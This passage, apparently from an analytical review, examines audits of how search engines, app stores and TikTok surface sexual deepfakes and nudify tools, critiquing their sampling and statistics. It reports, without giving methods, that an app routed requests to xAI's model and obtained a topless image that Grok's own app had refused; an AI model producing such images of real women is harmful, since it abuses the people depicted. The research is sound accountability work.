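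Google's change is harder to score. Digitalt Ansvar concluded that the risk had risen slightly based on the number of harmful results but fallen based on their placement, and it declined to give a single verdict. Its charts show the placements but do not convert them into exposure, and the size of the improvement depends heavily on that conversion. In a hypothetical example, harmful pages fill places 1 to 26 in 2024 and places 21 to 53 in 2025. With the logarithmic discount, total exposure falls from 8.3 to 6.4, about a quarter. If attention is proportional to 1/rank, it falls from 3.9 to 1.0, about three quarters. A searcher who never leaves the first page would see ten harmful results in 2024 and none in 2025.

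The rise from 26 to 33 may be due to chance. If each set of 100 results were a random sample from a large pool of matching pages, the difference between two samples would typically vary by about 6 percentage points, and the observed difference is 7. The true uncertainty is larger because one site can hold several places, which makes the results less independent. Bing's fall of 92 is far too large to be explained by chance.

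### Searches for tools in late 2025

Digitalt Ansvar used a search term that described the images. Two British audits published within two months of its report searched for the tools instead, and both found that Bing returned many of them.

ISD searched for three terms on Google, Yahoo and Bing, using a new Chrome account in the UK, and examined the first 20 results. It counted nudify tools' own sites and forums that linked directly to them. It did not count advertisements, as 404 Media noted, although 404 Media had found Google showing paid results for such apps the year before. Bing did worst, with a nudify tool as the top result for all three terms and, for one term, every result leading to a tool. Google and Yahoo each ranked a tool first for at least one term.

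ISD's choice of search terms probably made the engines look worse. It had already compiled a list of 31 tools, and it picked words that journalists used and that appeared often in the tools' web addresses, including one that appeared in 13 of the 31. Pages named after a search term match it well, so these searches were likely to succeed. The choice is still realistic, because sellers presumably name their sites after what customers type. The method could also have made the engines look better, because ISD looked for tools on its own list and could have missed any it did not already know about.

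*A year on* (Lai, 2025) reports tests that the charity Internet Matters ran in November 2025. The charity searched on a desktop computer, using a home broadband connection with parental controls on and the engines' own filters at a blurred or moderate setting. It entered three phrases with nearly the same meaning (A, B and C in the table) and counted the nudify sites on the first page, excluding advertisements.

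| Phrase | Google | Bing | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 7 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| All three | 17 of 30 (57%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |

The totals assume that phrase A returned pages of the same length as the other phrases. On that basis Google did worst, but the whole difference between Google and Bing comes from phrase C. An audit using only phrase B would have reported a tie, and one using only phrase A would have reported that all three engines were clean. Google's count varied by nine across phrases, while counts for the same phrase varied by no more than seven across engines.

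Phrase A returned articles about nudify tools, which Lai took as a sign of growing awareness. Journalists now use the word, so their articles compete with the tools for places on the first page. The score of zero may therefore be due more to press coverage than to anything the search companies did. As in the worked example of a harm penalty, a tool drops down the list only if some harmless page is relevant enough to replace it.

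Internet Matters looked at all 21 sites its searches found, which makes its count more reliable than one based on descriptions. None of the sites checked visitors' ages, and around half showed sexualised, undressed women on the home page. The parental controls and partial filters had not kept the sites out of the search results. A filter that blurs explicit pictures does not affect plain text links.

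### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Searches | Terms | Depth | Safe-search filter | Google | Bing | Third engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC Chicago | January 2024, American broadcaster | 36 celebrity names plus a word for deepfakes | Top results | Off | 34 of 36 names | 35 of 36 names | None |
| The Salt Lake Tribune | March 2024, American columnist | One search | Top 10 videos | Not stated | 7 | 10 | Yahoo 0 |
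| Digitalt Ansvar | February 2024, Danish group | One term for sexual deepfakes | 100 | Not stated | 26 | 92 | DuckDuckGo 65 |
| Digitalt Ansvar | October 2025, Danish group | Same term | 100 | Not stated | 33, lower down | 0 | DuckDuckGo 0 |
| ISD | Published October 2025, UK | Three terms for tools | 20 | Not stated | At least 1 per term | First place for every term | Yahoo at least 1 per term |
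| Lai | November 2025, UK | Three phrases for tools | First page | Blurred or moderate | 0 to 9 of 10 | 0 to 8 of 10 | Yahoo 0 to 7 of 7 |

The audits conflict most over Bing, which returned nothing harmful in Digitalt Ansvar's October search but 8 nudify sites out of 10 results for phrase B a month later. Digitalt Ansvar counted tools as well as images, so the difference probably comes from the search terms rather than its definition of harm. Bing would produce this pattern if it had a rule for particular words, or had cleaned up the results for one well-known term, and had missed a synonym.

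Bing's results may also have changed during 2025. One of ISD's terms shares its main word with phrase A. ISD found a tool in first place on Bing for that term, while Internet Matters found none on the first page for phrase A. Reading 20 results instead of 10 cannot explain the difference, because a tool in first place would appear in both. ISD does not date its searches, but its traffic figures are from May 2025. Microsoft could have cleaned up the results for the best-known terms between then and October and missed phrase B. That would reconcile all three audits of late 2025, though the extra word in phrase A or the moderate filter might also explain the difference.

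On this reading, Bing was worse than Google until sometime in 2025 and no worse afterwards. In every search for deepfakes or tools dated October or November 2025, Google returned at least as many harmful results as Bing.

Google's own results also conflict. Digitalt Ansvar found harmful results further down than before, yet nudify sites took 8 of Google's first ten places for phrase B and 9 for phrase C. This may be because some terms are used to find images and others to find tools. According to Digitalt Ansvar, Google's 2024 ranking change lowers sites that have attracted many removal requests. A site that publishes fakes of famous women will attract such requests, but a nudify tool delivers each picture privately to the customer, so the woman in the picture has no page to report.

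The number of results an audit checks matters most when an engine demotes pages without delisting them. If Digitalt Ansvar had checked only the first ten results, it would have recorded Google's lower placements as fewer results, and probably as a clear success. An audit of 100 results gives the first and ninety-fifth results the same weight. Both depths are valid, but counts at 10, 20 and 100 results measure different things, so a ranking of engines should not mix them.

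The audits also differ in what they count. Offlimits' *10 Nudify websites examined*, a Dutch report from November 2025, describes a Google search whose first results were overview pages that discuss and promote nudify sites. Offlimits, which works against online abuse, then examined ten tools listed at the top of those pages. An auditor who counted only the tools would have scored these search results as harmless. ISD's rule would include a forum that links to tools, whereas Internet Matters counted only the nudify sites. An overview page is one click from the tools, and it may be more useful to a newcomer than a tool's own site because it compares several.

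A searcher's location affects both which results appear and what happens after a click. According to *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*, by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, the seven most widely used "nudifying" services in Australia have either withdrawn or taken steps to comply with the law. An auditor in Australia who judged results by their descriptions might still count a site that no longer serves Australians, while an auditor in Britain could open the same link and use the tool.

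Search filters depend on who is searching as well as where. Information Age reports that Australian rules require search engines to apply their strictest filter by default to signed-in users they judge likely to be under 18. A tester using a fresh adult account will therefore see different results from a signed-in 14-year-old. Internet Matters came closest to reproducing the conditions of a family home, but parental controls on a broadband line do not identify the user to a search engine as a child.

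Yahoo and DuckDuckGo both draw on Bing, so an audit of Google, Bing and Yahoo tests only two suppliers. Bad scores from all three are therefore weaker evidence of an industry-wide failure than they would be if the engines were independent. In the November test, Bing and Yahoo returned similar numbers for every phrase, as expected from a shared supplier. ISD found a larger difference between them, so Yahoo does not simply copy Bing's list.

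### Evidence from 2026

The results for Google and Bing above are now more than a year old. *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), published in July by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, tested the same two engines for links to pornography sites with no age checks or similar protections. These links made up 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing, in searches designed to copy what a logged-out user sees. Most pornography is not synthetic abuse material, so these figures don't directly measure deepfakes. They show that Google's worse score for nudify tools in late 2025 did not extend to adult material in general.

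Hany Farid of Dartmouth College and Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan of Lancaster University used keyword searches and Google's alert service to collect 400 web addresses over six weeks in February and March 2026. They narrowed these to 88 sites that actively hosted AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). Most of the images showed celebrities or women working in politics or activism. The study did not score the search engines.

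That is 22 sites for every 100 addresses. Several addresses can belong to one site, and a nudify tool that hosts no images would not qualify, so the other four fifths of keyword results are not necessarily harmless. The ratio is still a reason not to treat every keyword match as abuse material. The study found dozens of live abuse sites through six weeks of ordinary searching and alerts in 2026, but it does not show how high any engine ranked them.

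Ofcom may produce a fuller comparison. Its *Transparency notice* set out plans to send queries in the summer of 2026 to paid search and generative AI services through their APIs, which other software uses to connect to them. Sending both kinds of service the same queries would help show whether AI-powered search inherits the failures of ordinary search. However, API results may differ from what ordinary users see, because the consumer version can have its own filters and warnings.

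### What keyword audits leave out

A few searches on one day are a small sample of an engine's results. Ofcom's *Prevalence of Potentially Prohibited Items on Search Services*, a study of weapons and drugs, used a larger sample. It ran 384 searches on Google and Bing, covering 16 items in text, image, video and shopping search. For each search, the researchers scored 12 results drawn at random from the top 30, for a total of 4,608. Most of the tool audits left out image and video search, which would matter a great deal for deepfakes.

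Random sampling gives each of the top 30 results a 40% chance of selection, so it would miss a lone harmful page in first place in 60% of searches. The method estimates how common harmful pages are across the top 30 but is weak at detecting whether they rank first. An audit of deepfakes would do better to record every result on the first page, with its position, and sample only the results below that.

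Most of these audits also count links and ignore what surrounds them. According to Ding and colleagues, the state attorneys general complained in their letter to the search companies that common searches for sexual deepfakes and the tools to make them brought up no warnings. If two engines returned the same eight tools but only one showed a notice about the law above them, a keyword audit would score both engines the same, though the notice might turn some searchers away.

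The largest gap in keyword audits is that they don't measure how many people run the searches. The UK competition regulator's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* puts Google's share of general search above 90%. At a 90% share, Google would handle 900 of every 1,000 searches. If it showed one nudify tool on each results page and every other engine showed ten, Google would show these tools 900 times and the others 1,000 times in total. Google could therefore do about as much total harm as the other engines combined, despite showing a tenth as many tools per search. This assumes that people looking for these tools use Google as often as everyone else does, but they may switch to another engine if Google doesn't help them.

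Ofcom measured real behaviour more directly by monitoring the devices of children aged 8 to 14 who took part in a study. It found that 8% of them had visited a pornography site, and that 62% of those children, or about 5% of all the children monitored, had gone there straight from a search engine at least once. The figure covers pornography of every kind, but the same method could show how often people reach nudify tools through search. ISD estimated how many visits nudify sites receive, and Digitalt Ansvar estimated what share of their visitors arrive from search engines.

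An auditor also cannot know which words people use. If 90% of the people searching for these tools typed phrase A and 5% each typed B and C, the average Google search would return 0.85 nudify sites on the first page, based on the November counts. If 10% typed A and the rest split evenly between B and C, the average would be 7.65. Google's results for each phrase would be the same in both cases, but the second group would see nine times as many sites. Only the search companies' logs show which case is closer to the truth.

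## Audits that search for named people

Keyword audits test what people find when they search for deepfakes. A name audit searches for particular people and records the abuse material or tools that come up with their names. Its results are closer to what an employer, a voter or the victim herself would see. In *Libel Inc*, a study of websites that publish anonymous accusations, Bhalerao and McCoy observed that such posts can surface when an employer looks up an applicant, so the employer may see an accusation without looking for one.

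Fixing the list of names in advance also gives the auditor a known total. An auditor who searches for every member of a parliament can report the proportion of women and of men whose names returned deepfakes. A keyword audit cannot show what share of deepfake pages an engine returns, because nobody knows how many exist. NBC's celebrity searches did not measure these proportions, because they added a word for deepfakes to each name and so tested what people looking for deepfakes find.

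### Members of 27 parliaments

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that researches online harms, ran an early audit of this kind on the US Congress in 2024. It built a custom search engine to look for members' names, abbreviations and nicknames on 11 well-known deepfake sites, according to The 19th (2024). The group's summary, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, reports more than 35,000 items depicting 26 members.

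Benjamin Shultz, a researcher at the group, then applied the method to Europe. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), a brief for the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, describes searches for 5,872 national parliamentarians from all 27 EU countries, about 94% of the sitting members of their lower or single houses. The searches ran from 16 to 20 July 2026 and covered 160 websites known for deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women in public life. Shultz used Google Custom Search, which confines a search to a chosen list of sites, and set up eight search engines with 20 sites each. Software collected the results, and Shultz did not download or store any of the images.

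The searches returned hits for 138 women and nine men from 22 countries on 36 of the sites. *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* (Saliou, 2026) gives the rates as 7.3% of women and 0.2% of men, in parliaments where men outnumber women by more than two to one.

Shultz's main figure is an odds ratio of 33 between women and men. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds for women are 0.073/0.927, or 0.079. The odds for men, nine out of roughly 4,000, are about 0.0023, so the raw ratio is about 35. Shultz then adjusted for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law using logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. The ratio hardly changed, so differences in age or rank between the men and the women do not explain the gap.

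The "33 times" figure is much more precise than the data allow, because it divides by a count of only nine men. A rough 95% interval around the raw ratio runs from about 18 to 70, and even 18 times would be a very large gap. Shultz used Firth's correction, a variant of the regression that keeps so few cases from inflating the estimate.

The gap between women and men is probably wider for the worst material. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026) reports 38 cases in which the searches led to the fake images or videos themselves. Eight of the nine men turned up only in search records that an ordinary user could not find, so at least 37 of the 38 were women. That is about 2% of the women, compared with at most one man in 4,000. A few of the 38 cases, fewer than ten, may be conventional photo editing, and one is a downloadable AI model built to reproduce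 a politician's likeness.

### The hundred invented names

To check that the searches were not returning hits for any name, Shultz ran 100 names from a name generator through the same engines. Seven matched real adult performers, and the other 93 returned nothing. If Google had been returning loosely matching pages, the other names would have had hits too.

Shultz concludes that the hits reflect targeted activity, but the test does not establish this. A site that automatically made a page for every woman on a published list of politicians would also pass, because the invented names would not be on the list.

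The seven matches among the invented names amount to 7%, almost exactly the rate at which women parliamentarians turned up. If politicians shared names with performers as often as the invented people did, coincidence could produce that many hits. The finding therefore depends on someone checking that each page is about the politician, which is easy when the page has an official portrait and hard when the search record contains only a name. Politicians probably share names with performers less than 7% of the time, because name generators tend to combine common names, and many Finnish or Greek politicians have names that are rare among performers.

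The test measures false hits but not missed ones. A full-name search can miss a page that uses a nickname or a misspelling, so the American audit also searched for nicknames.

### Seniority and national law

Women who had been cabinet ministers or party leaders were much more likely to turn up than their junior colleagues. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws specifically against deepfakes.

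Both results contradict a smaller pilot, which Shultz described in a blog post also titled *Who Gets Deepfaked?*. Shultz searched two dozen sites for about 2,200 parliamentarians from eight democracies and found that seniority predicted little about who appeared, and that politicians in countries with explicit bans were less likely to appear. Eight countries are too few to establish the effect of a law, because one badly affected country without a ban could produce the pattern alone. The larger study is the better guide, but its explanation that the laws exist and are not enforced is untested, because its model included no measure of enforcement. A national ban might also do little to protect a country's politicians if the sites operate from abroad.

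### What "affected" covers

In late September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched 200 sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and found 50 of them, 46 women and four men. They found about one in six women MEPs, more than twice the rate for women in national parliaments. But the team had added 40 sites since its search for members of national parliaments, so the higher rate does not show that MEPs attract more abuse.

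Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images online. The rest fell into weaker categories, and one person could be in several:

| Category | What the search result led to | MEPs |
|---|---|---|
| Live imagery | Manipulated sexual images of the MEP | 8 |
| Gateway page | A page named for the MEP, with a biography or portrait beside a nudify tool | 22 |
| Other live page | An active page under the MEP's name, source photographs, or a request for a fake | 11 |
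| Leftover record | A search record whose content has gone, or may never have existed | 37 |
| Record from a removed site | A search record from a site that has been seized or otherwise removed | 26 |

The rows add up to 104 because some of the 50 MEPs appear in more than one. Shultz and colleagues report that 46 MEPs appear in at least one of the last two rows. The first three rows cover at least 22 people, if everyone in the smaller groups also had a gateway page, and at most 41, if nobody was in two groups. So for between nine and 28 of the 50, the only records were of pages that no longer worked. The headline "Fifty MEPs targeted by deepfakes" is fair only if those people count as targeted.

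The live count might also have been higher a month earlier. On 14 September, prosecutors seized 12 sites that sold deepfakes of about 1,200 people, according to *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026). Eight of these were among the 160 sites on Shultz's original list (5%), and closing them ended the exposure of 19 of the 147 national politicians (13%).

Search engines are least prepared for gateway pages. These look like fan profiles, with a politician's biography, ordinary photographs and links to her social media accounts. Some rate the women's bodies, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026). Each page also links to a nudify tool, so a visitor has the photographs and the software in one place. A gateway page may contain no explicit image, in which case nudity filters and hash matching will miss it. It also matches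 searches for the politician's name well because it is about her.

Visitors may rarely use the link, but the audits could not measure this. A count of gateway pages shows how many politicians somebody has singled out in this way, but the number of resulting fakes could be far higher or close to zero.

### Search records that outlast a site

When a harmful page stays in a search index, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the search engine is slow to remove it or the page is still online. The seizure of a whole site removes that doubt because every page goes offline at the same time, for reasons unconnected to Google or to any one politician. Any pages still in the index afterwards are there because of the search engine's delay. A seizure is therefore a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had.

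The United States seized two linked deepfake domains in June 2026, taking them offline, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and 4 million monthly views, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

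More than a month after the seizure, Shultz's July searches still returned 47 records from the larger domain for members of national parliaments. In late September, about 16 weeks after the seizure, searches still returned results from the same domain for ten MEPs. Google had also kept records for ten MEPs from the sites that the Manhattan prosecutors seized, but those seizures were only about two weeks old. A two-week delay may just be the normal interval before Google's crawler revisits a page, but a 16-week delay is much harder to excuse. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to delist seized domains automatically.

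Shultz calls this a controlled test, but it has no control, because the searches began after the seizure and there is no earlier count to compare with the 47. Google would have removed about a fifth of the records by July if its index had held 60 in May, or 95% if it had held 1,000. The July and September figures do not show a trend either, because one counts records for national politicians and the other counts MEPs. Repeating the same searches every week from the day of the next seizure would show how fast the records disappear.

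TechSpot reports that the seized addresses now lead to law-enforcement notices, which is one possible cause. A crawler that returns to an old address may get a working page instead of an error, and an error would show more clearly that the original page is gone.

The harm from the leftover records is less certain than the brief's wording suggests. It describes the 47 records as discoverable using Google, but Tech Times UK reports that the researchers could not find them through an ordinary Google search. An employer who searched for the politician's name would probably not have seen them. Google's AI answers rely on the same ranking systems as its ordinary results, so the records should usually not appear in those answers either, though the audits did not test this.

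After the American Sunlight Project told members of Congress about its findings in 2024, material depicting 14 of them disappeared within 48 hours. But traces of at least nine members remained on the sites' landing or search pages and as links in Google's index, according to the AI Incident Database.

### Pornographic bait on trusted sites

Dismislab, a fact-checking group, ran ordinary Google searches for one woman's name, so its audit shows where results rank, unlike the parliamentary audits, which searched known abuse sites. The woman lives in Assam, India, and police allege that her former partner profited from fabricated explicit images of her. An Instagram account that impersonated her with AI-generated pictures had gained more than a million followers.

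On 21 July 2025, about a week after the arrest, 59 of the 109 results for her name were spam, according to Toma in *First harassed by a deepfake then by porn links dominating search results*. Five of these were on the first page, including the top two results, which both promised explicit videos of her. The first credible news report, a video explaining how her former partner had framed her, came third.

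Spam filled half of the page, but its positions gave it a larger share of the exposure. If the first page had ten results and exposure follows the logarithmic discount used earlier, the top two places and any three places below the news report together account for between 56% and 62% of the page's exposure.

Over the next four weeks, Dismislab repeated the search with three Google accounts with cleared histories, through connections in Singapore, Tokyo and Amsterdam. The spam kept appearing, often above the news, so one user's history or location did not explain it.

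The spam reached the top because it sat on other people's websites. Cornell University's domain held 21 of the 59 spam links and New York State's held 20. Over the month, at least 29 domains carried such links, including those of MIT, Dell and a chess site. Attackers get in through neglected upload forms, outdated plug-ins and badly configured cloud storage, and add pages that the site's owners rarely notice. They presumably earn money from the pornography and betting sites to which the pages redirect visitors.

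The site that hosts a page affects its search ranking, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a search engine scores a page by adding its match with the query to the reputation of its site, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's real formula is far more complex. A spam page stuffed with the woman's name might match at 0.9. On a new site with a reputation of 0.1, it scores 1.0 and ranks below a news article with a match of 0.7 and a reputation of 0.8, which scores 1.5. If the attacker plants the same page on a university site with a reputation of 0.8, it scores 1.7 and ranks above the article.

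Toma describes the extra weight for .edu and .gov addresses only as a long-standing perception, though The Business Standard reported it as fact. The mechanism works without it, since companies with ordinary .com addresses were among the hosts. Any site that Google's systems rate highly would work.

Remedies that apply to a whole site don't work against this kind of abuse. Google can demote or delist a dedicated deepfake site, but it cannot sensibly do that to Cornell's, so it has to find the bad pages or sections one by one. Since 2024 Google has had a policy against pages that exploit their host's ranking, but the spam still ranked first and second in July 2025.

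By the end of the month, many of the spam links no longer led to active content, but their headlines still appeared prominently in the results. Unlike with the 47 records, anyone who searched for the name could see the listings for dead pages. A reader who doesn't click sees only the headline, so it makes little difference to the woman whether the page works.

Spammers seem to follow names in the news. Dismislab found the same pattern for a teacher in Dhaka after a clip from an online class went viral. A spam page on a University of Maryland site was among the first results for her name. The cybersecurity company UpGuard used copyright takedown records to trace similar spam that uses the names of performers on the subscription site OnlyFans, and found thousands of affected government and education domains. Performers own their pictures and can demand removal under copyright law, but harassment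 victims can't do this when the spam uses only their names.

These findings do not show how often an ordinary person's name attracts spam, because Dismislab picked women who were already at the centre of a scandal, when such bait works best.

### What a restricted search cannot show

In a custom search confined to a list of abuse sites, a gateway page competes only with other pages on those sites. In an ordinary search for a cabinet minister, it also has to outrank thousands of news stories, official biographies and encyclopaedia entries, so a page that comes first in the custom search can be on page 40 of the ordinary one. A hit in the custom search therefore shows that Google has indexed the page, but not that a voter who typed in the minister's name would see it. Neither of Shultz's European studies supports a claim that Google promotes deepfakes of politicians.

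The counts can also be too low. The engines cover only pages that Google had indexed on sites the researchers already knew, so they miss new sites, closed chat groups and pictures made with a nudify tool but never published. In the pilot's write-up, Shultz concedes that custom search engines cannot give a reasonable estimate of the problem's scale until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

Search results for politicians are also a poor basis for generalising about ranking. Politicians are convenient to audit because their names are public, but they have a lot of legitimate coverage that pushes abuse down the page. A teacher or a teenager may have only three or four legitimate results, so a single abusive page about them could reach the top even if it isn't hosted on a hijacked university site. Auditing private people would mean compiling a list of likely victims, which would itself put them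 at risk. Volunteers could avoid most of that risk by searching for their own names and reporting the position of each result.

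## Suggestions, adverts and recommendation feeds

Keyword audits and name audits both start with a typed query. If a nudify tool appears in the results, that is partly because of the query and partly because of the ranking, and outsiders can rarely separate the two. App stores, search boxes and social feeds also show people things they did not request, such as autocomplete suggestions, adverts above the results, and videos picked by a recommender system. These are stronger evidence of amplification because a request cannot explain them.

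The effect of a suggestion can be measured against the same service with suggestions switched off, whereas an auditor of search results has to argue about which ordering is the fair comparison. Suppose 1,000 people start typing a general word into an app store, and the store suggests a more specific query that leads to nudify tools. If 50 of them tap on it and ten of those would have typed it anyway, the suggestion has caused 40 extra searches. An outsider can see the suggestion but not the 50 or the ten, so an audit can show that a store steers people towards the tools but not how many people follow.

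This evidence is strongest when the account is new and empty. Suggestions partly reflect what the user has already typed, and feeds partly reflect what the user has already watched.

### Apple's and Google's app stores

The most detailed test of suggestions for nudify tools is the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026. The group had found more than 100 such apps in the two stores in January, and then examined how the stores led people to them. Its researchers used an iPhone and an Android phone with new accounts and no other activity. They typed seven search terms, ranging from common names for nudify tools to broader terms for face-swapping and adult AI, and recorded each store's suggestions after every keystroke. They then downloaded and tested the first ten apps for each term, including any adverts among them. They uploaded AI-made photos of fictional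 women, so the test produced no fakes of real people.

Apple's store returned 46 different apps, of which 18 (39%) could digitally undress the woman in the photo. Google's store returned 49, of which 20 (41%) could. With so few apps, the difference between the two percentages is not meaningful.

The 40% figure is a share of apps, not of exposure, because the group counted each app once. A tool that ranked first for five terms had the same weight as one that came tenth for a single term. Seven searches with ten results each gave 70 places per store, and about a third of those went to apps that had already appeared for another term. The share of attention that went to nudify tools could therefore be well above or below 40%.

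The count also seems to cover more than nudity. The Tech Transparency Project describes the 40% as apps that could render women nude or scantily clad, and several apps in Google's results refused to remove a woman's top but would put her in a bikini. Two of them had produced nudes in January but no longer did. The company behind one chatbot app replied that swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition. That defence is weak when the photograph shows a classmate who never agreed to the edit, but 40% may overstate the share of apps that produce full nudes. The count could also be too low, because the researchers used only free features and may have missed functions behind a paywall.

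Grok came first in several searches. The researchers left it out of the tally because its app blocked their attempts to undress women. But a different app in Apple's results, which sent images to Grok's maker, xAI, for processing, returned a topless picture of a woman. The developer said it had not known that Grok could produce such content, and tightened the settings. A store that reviews an app once can miss such problems, because the app's abilities depend on an outside model that can change at any time.

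Apple's store made no suggestions for one of the best-known names for nudify tools, which looks like a deliberate block. It made multiple suggestions for the other terms, and these led to nine nudify apps. The top result for one suggested query turned a photo of a clothed woman into a video of her undressing. Blocking a single word but not related terms would produce this pattern, and may have done so on Bing.

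The evidence against Google's suggestions is weaker. The suggestions led to only two apps, and neither produced a nude in the test. One had no free features to try, and the other refused the request but put the woman in a bikini.

All seven terms related to sexual or face-altering AI, so the test shows that the stores extend an interest the user has already expressed, but not whether they create one. The researchers did not run a test starting from ordinary photo-editing terms, which would come closer to answering that question.

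AI answer engines also generate related searches, through query fan-out, but out of the user's sight. The Tech Transparency Project could record each store's suggestions because they appeared on the screen, but an auditor of AI answers can record the queries only if the company displays them.

### Paid places

Apple sells and places all the adverts in its app store, choosing them by relevance to the search and by how much the advertiser bids. For three of the seven terms, the first result was an advert for an app that produced a topless picture or video of the test subject. Apple's rules prohibit adverts that promote adult themes.

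Under the logarithmic discount, the first of ten results receives 22% of the page's exposure, about three and a half times as much as the tenth. Buying first place for an app that would otherwise rank tenth probably increases its exposure by less than this, because some people skip anything labelled as an advert.

Google's store showed adverts above the results and, for two of the terms, a sideways-scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps in the middle of the top ten. The row was the same both times, and many of the apps were openly pornographic. One offered templates for undressing a real person in a photo and for depicting that person in forced sex. Google's advertising rules ban material that promotes nonconsensual sexual themes, simulated or real. Another app was rated for ages 13 and up.

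An advert is harder for a company to excuse than a search result, because the company has taken money for the placement and has its own rules on what advertisers may promote. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that revenue may explain why the stores have been less than vigilant, but it has no direct evidence of motive. Its figures of 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue are lifetime totals for the apps, so they do not measure how many people installed an app after seeing a suggestion or an advert.

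Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven after the group and Bloomberg News shared the findings. Apple declined to comment. A Google spokesperson said the company had suspended many of the apps and investigates reported violations. Neither company explained why its search function pointed to these apps. Across both stores, 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Google's spokesperson said the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the age ratings in its store.

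A company that waits for reports relies on outsiders to find nudify apps. Two weeks before the test came out, US senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Google's chief executive and asked, among other things, how many of these apps the company had identified through its own processes (Ossoff, 2026). Removing an app also doesn't change the ranking that surfaced it, so the next app that matches the search term moves up.

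Google had already faced this problem in web search. In 2024 Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes the newsletter Faked Up, found that searches for nudify tools brought up paid links to them. 404 Media reported that the links appeared even though Google had recently tightened its advertising policy on such content and begun to demote the tools in its ordinary results. Google permanently suspended the advertiser. Demotion is weak unless the company's advertising side enforces the same rule, because a site that has fallen off the first page can pay to return to it. The British keyword audits of late 2025 excluded adverts, so they do not show whether Google has fixed the problem.

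### Test accounts on TikTok and Instagram

Researchers usually cannot see the model that picks the items in a feed, so they infer its behaviour from what it shows to accounts they control. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual steps. Researchers choose a question, write a user profile and a matching sequence of actions, have bots or people carry out the actions, and record what the platform recommends.

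Global Witness, a British campaign group, tested the search suggestions that TikTok gives to children. In late July and early August 2025, it set up four accounts that claimed to belong to 13-year-olds and turned on the safety settings, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. WJBC, an Illinois radio station, reports that the researchers used phones with no search history and were repeating an earlier experiment that had produced similar results. Across both experiments, according to KVIA, a Texas television station, three of the seven accounts received sexualised suggestions the first time the user clicked on the search bar, and all seven reached pornography within a few clicks.

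Of all the audits, this one comes closest to a pure case of a platform suggesting material the user did not ask for. The user had typed nothing and watched nothing, so the suggestions must have come from TikTok's defaults, which presumably draw on what other people search for. However, the sample is tiny, and a result of three accounts out of seven means the true rate for new child accounts could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. The material was pornography in general, and the coverage does not identify any of it as deepfakes. TikTok said it had removed the content that broke its rules and improved its suggestions.

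*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a broader study of AI-generated material by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits platforms, examined search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. AI Forensics chose search results over feeds because a feed shows more AI content to people who engage with it and less to people who avoid it. According to its summary, annotators reviewed the top 30 results for each of 13 hashtags, on subjects such as health, history and the pope. This is a sound way to measure how often AI images come up for people who did not search for them, but the subjects had nothing to do with abuse material.

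Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, used TikTok's feed to find accounts that post almost only AI-generated content. They trained a new account by watching a few dozen AI-generated videos. Then, in three two-hour sessions, they watched every AI-generated post in the feed to the end and swiped past everything else within five seconds. They monitored 354 of the accounts they found for a month in August and September 2025. Together, these accounts had published more than 43,000 posts and drawn 4.5 billion views.

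Almost a third of the accounts posted content that sexualised women's bodies, and some specialised in figures that looked like young girls. Much of this content falls outside synthetic abuse material because it shows invented adults, but the childlike figures are either borderline cases or clear ones. The share is not a reliable estimate for TikTok as a whole because, as Stanusch and colleagues acknowledge, engaging with one type of post brought more of the same, which biased their sample towards sexualised accounts.

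Their data allow a rough comparison of what accounts posted with what people saw. Five of the ten accounts that uploaded most during the month posted sexualised images of women or girls, but none of the ten with the most views did. Those five contributed 773 of the top ten uploaders' 1,748 posts, or 44%. Multiplying each account's posts by its average views gives them about 14 million of the group's 34 million views, or 42%. Within this small group, sexualised posts therefore drew about as many views on average as other AI-generated posts, which is no sign that the feed favoured them. However, two accounts supplied most of the sexualised views, so one viral video could have changed the result. The view counts also include views from search, shared links and account pages, and TikTok may have been limiting the reach of some sexualised posts.

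Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, found material closer to the definition of abuse. Desmarais (2025) reports in Euronews that it identified more than 20 TikTok accounts with over 5,200 videos of AI-generated girls in bikinis, school uniforms and tight clothing. Duffy reports in the CNN article *Videos of sexually suggestive, AI-generated children are racking up millions of likes* that Maldita found them through test accounts it uses to monitor disinformation. This suggests the feed offered the videos to accounts that were not looking for them, but Maldita did not record how often this happened or compare it with anything. Comments under many of the videos linked to private chats that advertised child sexual abuse material.

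Fifteen of the accounts had published 3,900 videos and collected more than 2 million likes, or roughly 500 per video. The likes show that people saw the videos, but the total doesn't separate followers from strangers who came across the videos in a feed.

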